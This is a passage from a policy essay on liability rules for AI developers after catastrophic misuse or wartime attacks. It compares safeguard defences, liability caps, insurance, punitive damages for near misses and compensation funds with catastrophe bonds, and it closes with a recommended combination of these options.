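A conditional defence gives developers a strong incentive to reach the approved standard but no reason to go further, even when extra precautions would be worth their cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra filter costs $20 million a year and would prevent $50 million of expected harm from misuse. A developer liable for all misuse would buy the filter because doing so saves it $30 million. A developer that already meets the standard would gain nothing from buying it, since it is excused from liability either way.

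Weil makes the same criticism of a position that Anthropic took in 2024 on a California bill. The company accepted liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and this materially contributed to the disaster, even if someone downstream had partly caused it. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so best practice may not be good enough. A developer whose model could help build a bioweapon may need to withhold it, which a standard of care seldom requires.

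Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, worries about the opposite error, penalizing developers for adding safeguards. Some American product law treats any departure from the maker's intended design as a malfunction, for which the maker is strictly liable. Since developers build filters to stop harmful content, every harmful answer that gets through would count as a malfunction, and a company could face more liability for having a filter than for having none, which he calls a "perfection tax". He would instead ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect after an adequate warning.

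His worry is about rules that base liability on a safeguard's failure. A convention that imposes liability for the harm itself treats developers with and without filters alike, so it does not penalize them for having one. The consumer test also suits buyers better than the victims of an attack, who bought nothing and received no warning.

### A cap instead of a defence

A treaty could keep the developer liable for attacks but limit the amount:

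> The operator's liability for one incident shall not exceed [higher limit]. If the operator proves that the damage resulted from an act of armed conflict, or from an intentional act that a third party committed despite approved safeguards, its liability shall not exceed [lower limit]. Neither limit protects an operator that recklessly ignored a known danger. The operator shall hold insurance up to the lower limit.

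Here good safeguards reduce the bill without cancelling it, so the widower always has a claim.

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* is the fullest argument for caps on AI liability. He doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly reduce their activity. He has more hope for compulsory insurance. The companies leading the race are probably those that most underestimate the risk, and premiums would make them pay for it before anything goes wrong. Insurers would also have to pool their money to cover catastrophic losses, which would give them a shared reason to inspect developers.

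Trout does not discuss war or crimes by third parties. His scheme waives most defences based on the developer's fault or the victim's conduct, and he suggests that weapons risks could help define the events it covers, so it seems to cover misuse. It may not cover war, because the Price-Anderson Act, his American model, excludes claims arising from an act of war from the liability it regulates. A legislature that copied the Act's definitions could therefore adopt a war exoneration without debating it.

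Weil objects that a cap like the one in Price-Anderson makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, because a cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. It does weaken that incentive, although bankruptcy does so in the same way. Capped liability does not compensate victims of large disasters very well either, because the limit stays the same however large the loss is.

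#### Paying for near misses

Weil instead proposes punitive damages, awarded on top of the victim's loss, when a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. In one of his examples, releasing a system carried a 0.01 per cent risk of a million deaths and a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. Counting only people alive today, that is an expected 8,100 deaths, or about $81 billion. Courts would spread this sum over the smaller cases in which victims can sue.

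The method depends on having enough smaller cases. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could reflect harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, or $10 trillion at today's limit of $10 billion. With ten near misses for every catastrophe, they could reflect harms only up to $100 billion.

If an exoneration clause excused a developer for misuse after a small poisoning, a court would have no award to which it could add punitive damages, and the near miss would cost the company nothing. Many European courts also refuse to enforce punitive damages, so a treaty is unlikely to include them. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes sending part of such damages to an AI safety fund. A convention could get a similar effect by raising a developer's contributions to a compensation fund after each near miss.

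### A fund for excused harm

If the developer keeps a defence, someone else has to pay:

> If the operator is not liable because of Article [X], the Fund shall pay victims what the operator would have owed. Every operator shall contribute annually in proportion to its computing power, its AI revenue and its safety record. If the Fund cannot pay in full, the State where the operator has its principal office shall pay the remainder up to [limit].

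Friedman's proposal supplies part of this design. When a catastrophe costs more than the liable frontier company can pay, the other frontier companies would jointly cover the excess, and riskier companies would pay a larger share. He suggests estimating risk from measures such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the American deposit insurer estimates banks' risk from financial data. His scheme applies only when someone is liable, so a treaty would have to extend it to attacks for which the developer has a defence.

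He expects the shared bill to make rivals watch one another, and the nuclear industry's experience offers some support for this. American utilities set up a body to inspect each other's plants after the Three Mile Island accident. According to Trout, the body once told a utility's board and the regulator about warnings that the utility's top managers had ignored, which led to the managers' removal. It is doubtful that AI companies racing one another would share that much information.

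The fund could raise part of its money by selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers estimates that if five developers each paid $10 million a year, those payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is only about 0.03 per cent of a $16 trillion loss. Private money on this scale can help the victims of a small attack, but only governments could pay for a large one.

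These bonds could suit excused harm because the payout can depend on a measurable event instead of a court's finding of liability, so nobody would need to identify the attacker first. However, a badly chosen trigger could delay the payout. The World Bank sold bonds in 2017 to provide quick money in a pandemic, but they paid out nearly $200 million only in spring 2020, after Covid-19 had spread around the world.

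Unlike the oil fund, an AI fund should also collect its money in advance, because a major AI disaster would probably cut the value of all AI companies just when they had to pay.

### Combining the options

The table assumes that the developer can pay up to any cap and that victims can prove causation.

| Option | Private misuse | Attack in wartime | Reason to improve safeguards | Main difficulty |
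|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exoneration | Developer pays | Developer pays | Strong, up to what the developer owns | War could bankrupt it, and states may not ratify |
| War defence only | Developer pays | Nobody, unless national law helps | Strong in peacetime, weak for wartime use | Telling covert attacks from war |
| War defence plus a defence for approved safeguards | Nobody if the safeguards qualified | Nobody, unless national law helps | Strong up to the standard, none beyond it | Who approves the safeguards |
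| Cap instead of a defence | Developer pays up to the cap | Developer pays up to the lower cap | Moderate | Large disasters get cents on the dollar |
| War defence with a fund | Developer pays | Fund, then the state | As for the war defence | Governments must promise the money |

The most promising option is probably to combine capped developer liability and compulsory insurance for everything short of war with a fund that compensates victims when the revised war defence succeeds. Developers would pay for the harm they can do most to prevent, and governments would pay for war damage, which the drafters of the nuclear conventions called the responsibility of the state.

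The convention should also require the developer to pay victims first, up to its cap, and let it recover the money from the fund if it later proves that the attack was an act of war. This would help victims more than any refinement of the clause's wording, because a dispute over whether hackers were soldiers can last for years and victims would not have to wait for the outcome. The rule works only if the fund's limit is at least as high as the developer's. Otherwise the developer might not recover everything it paid, even after proving an act of war.
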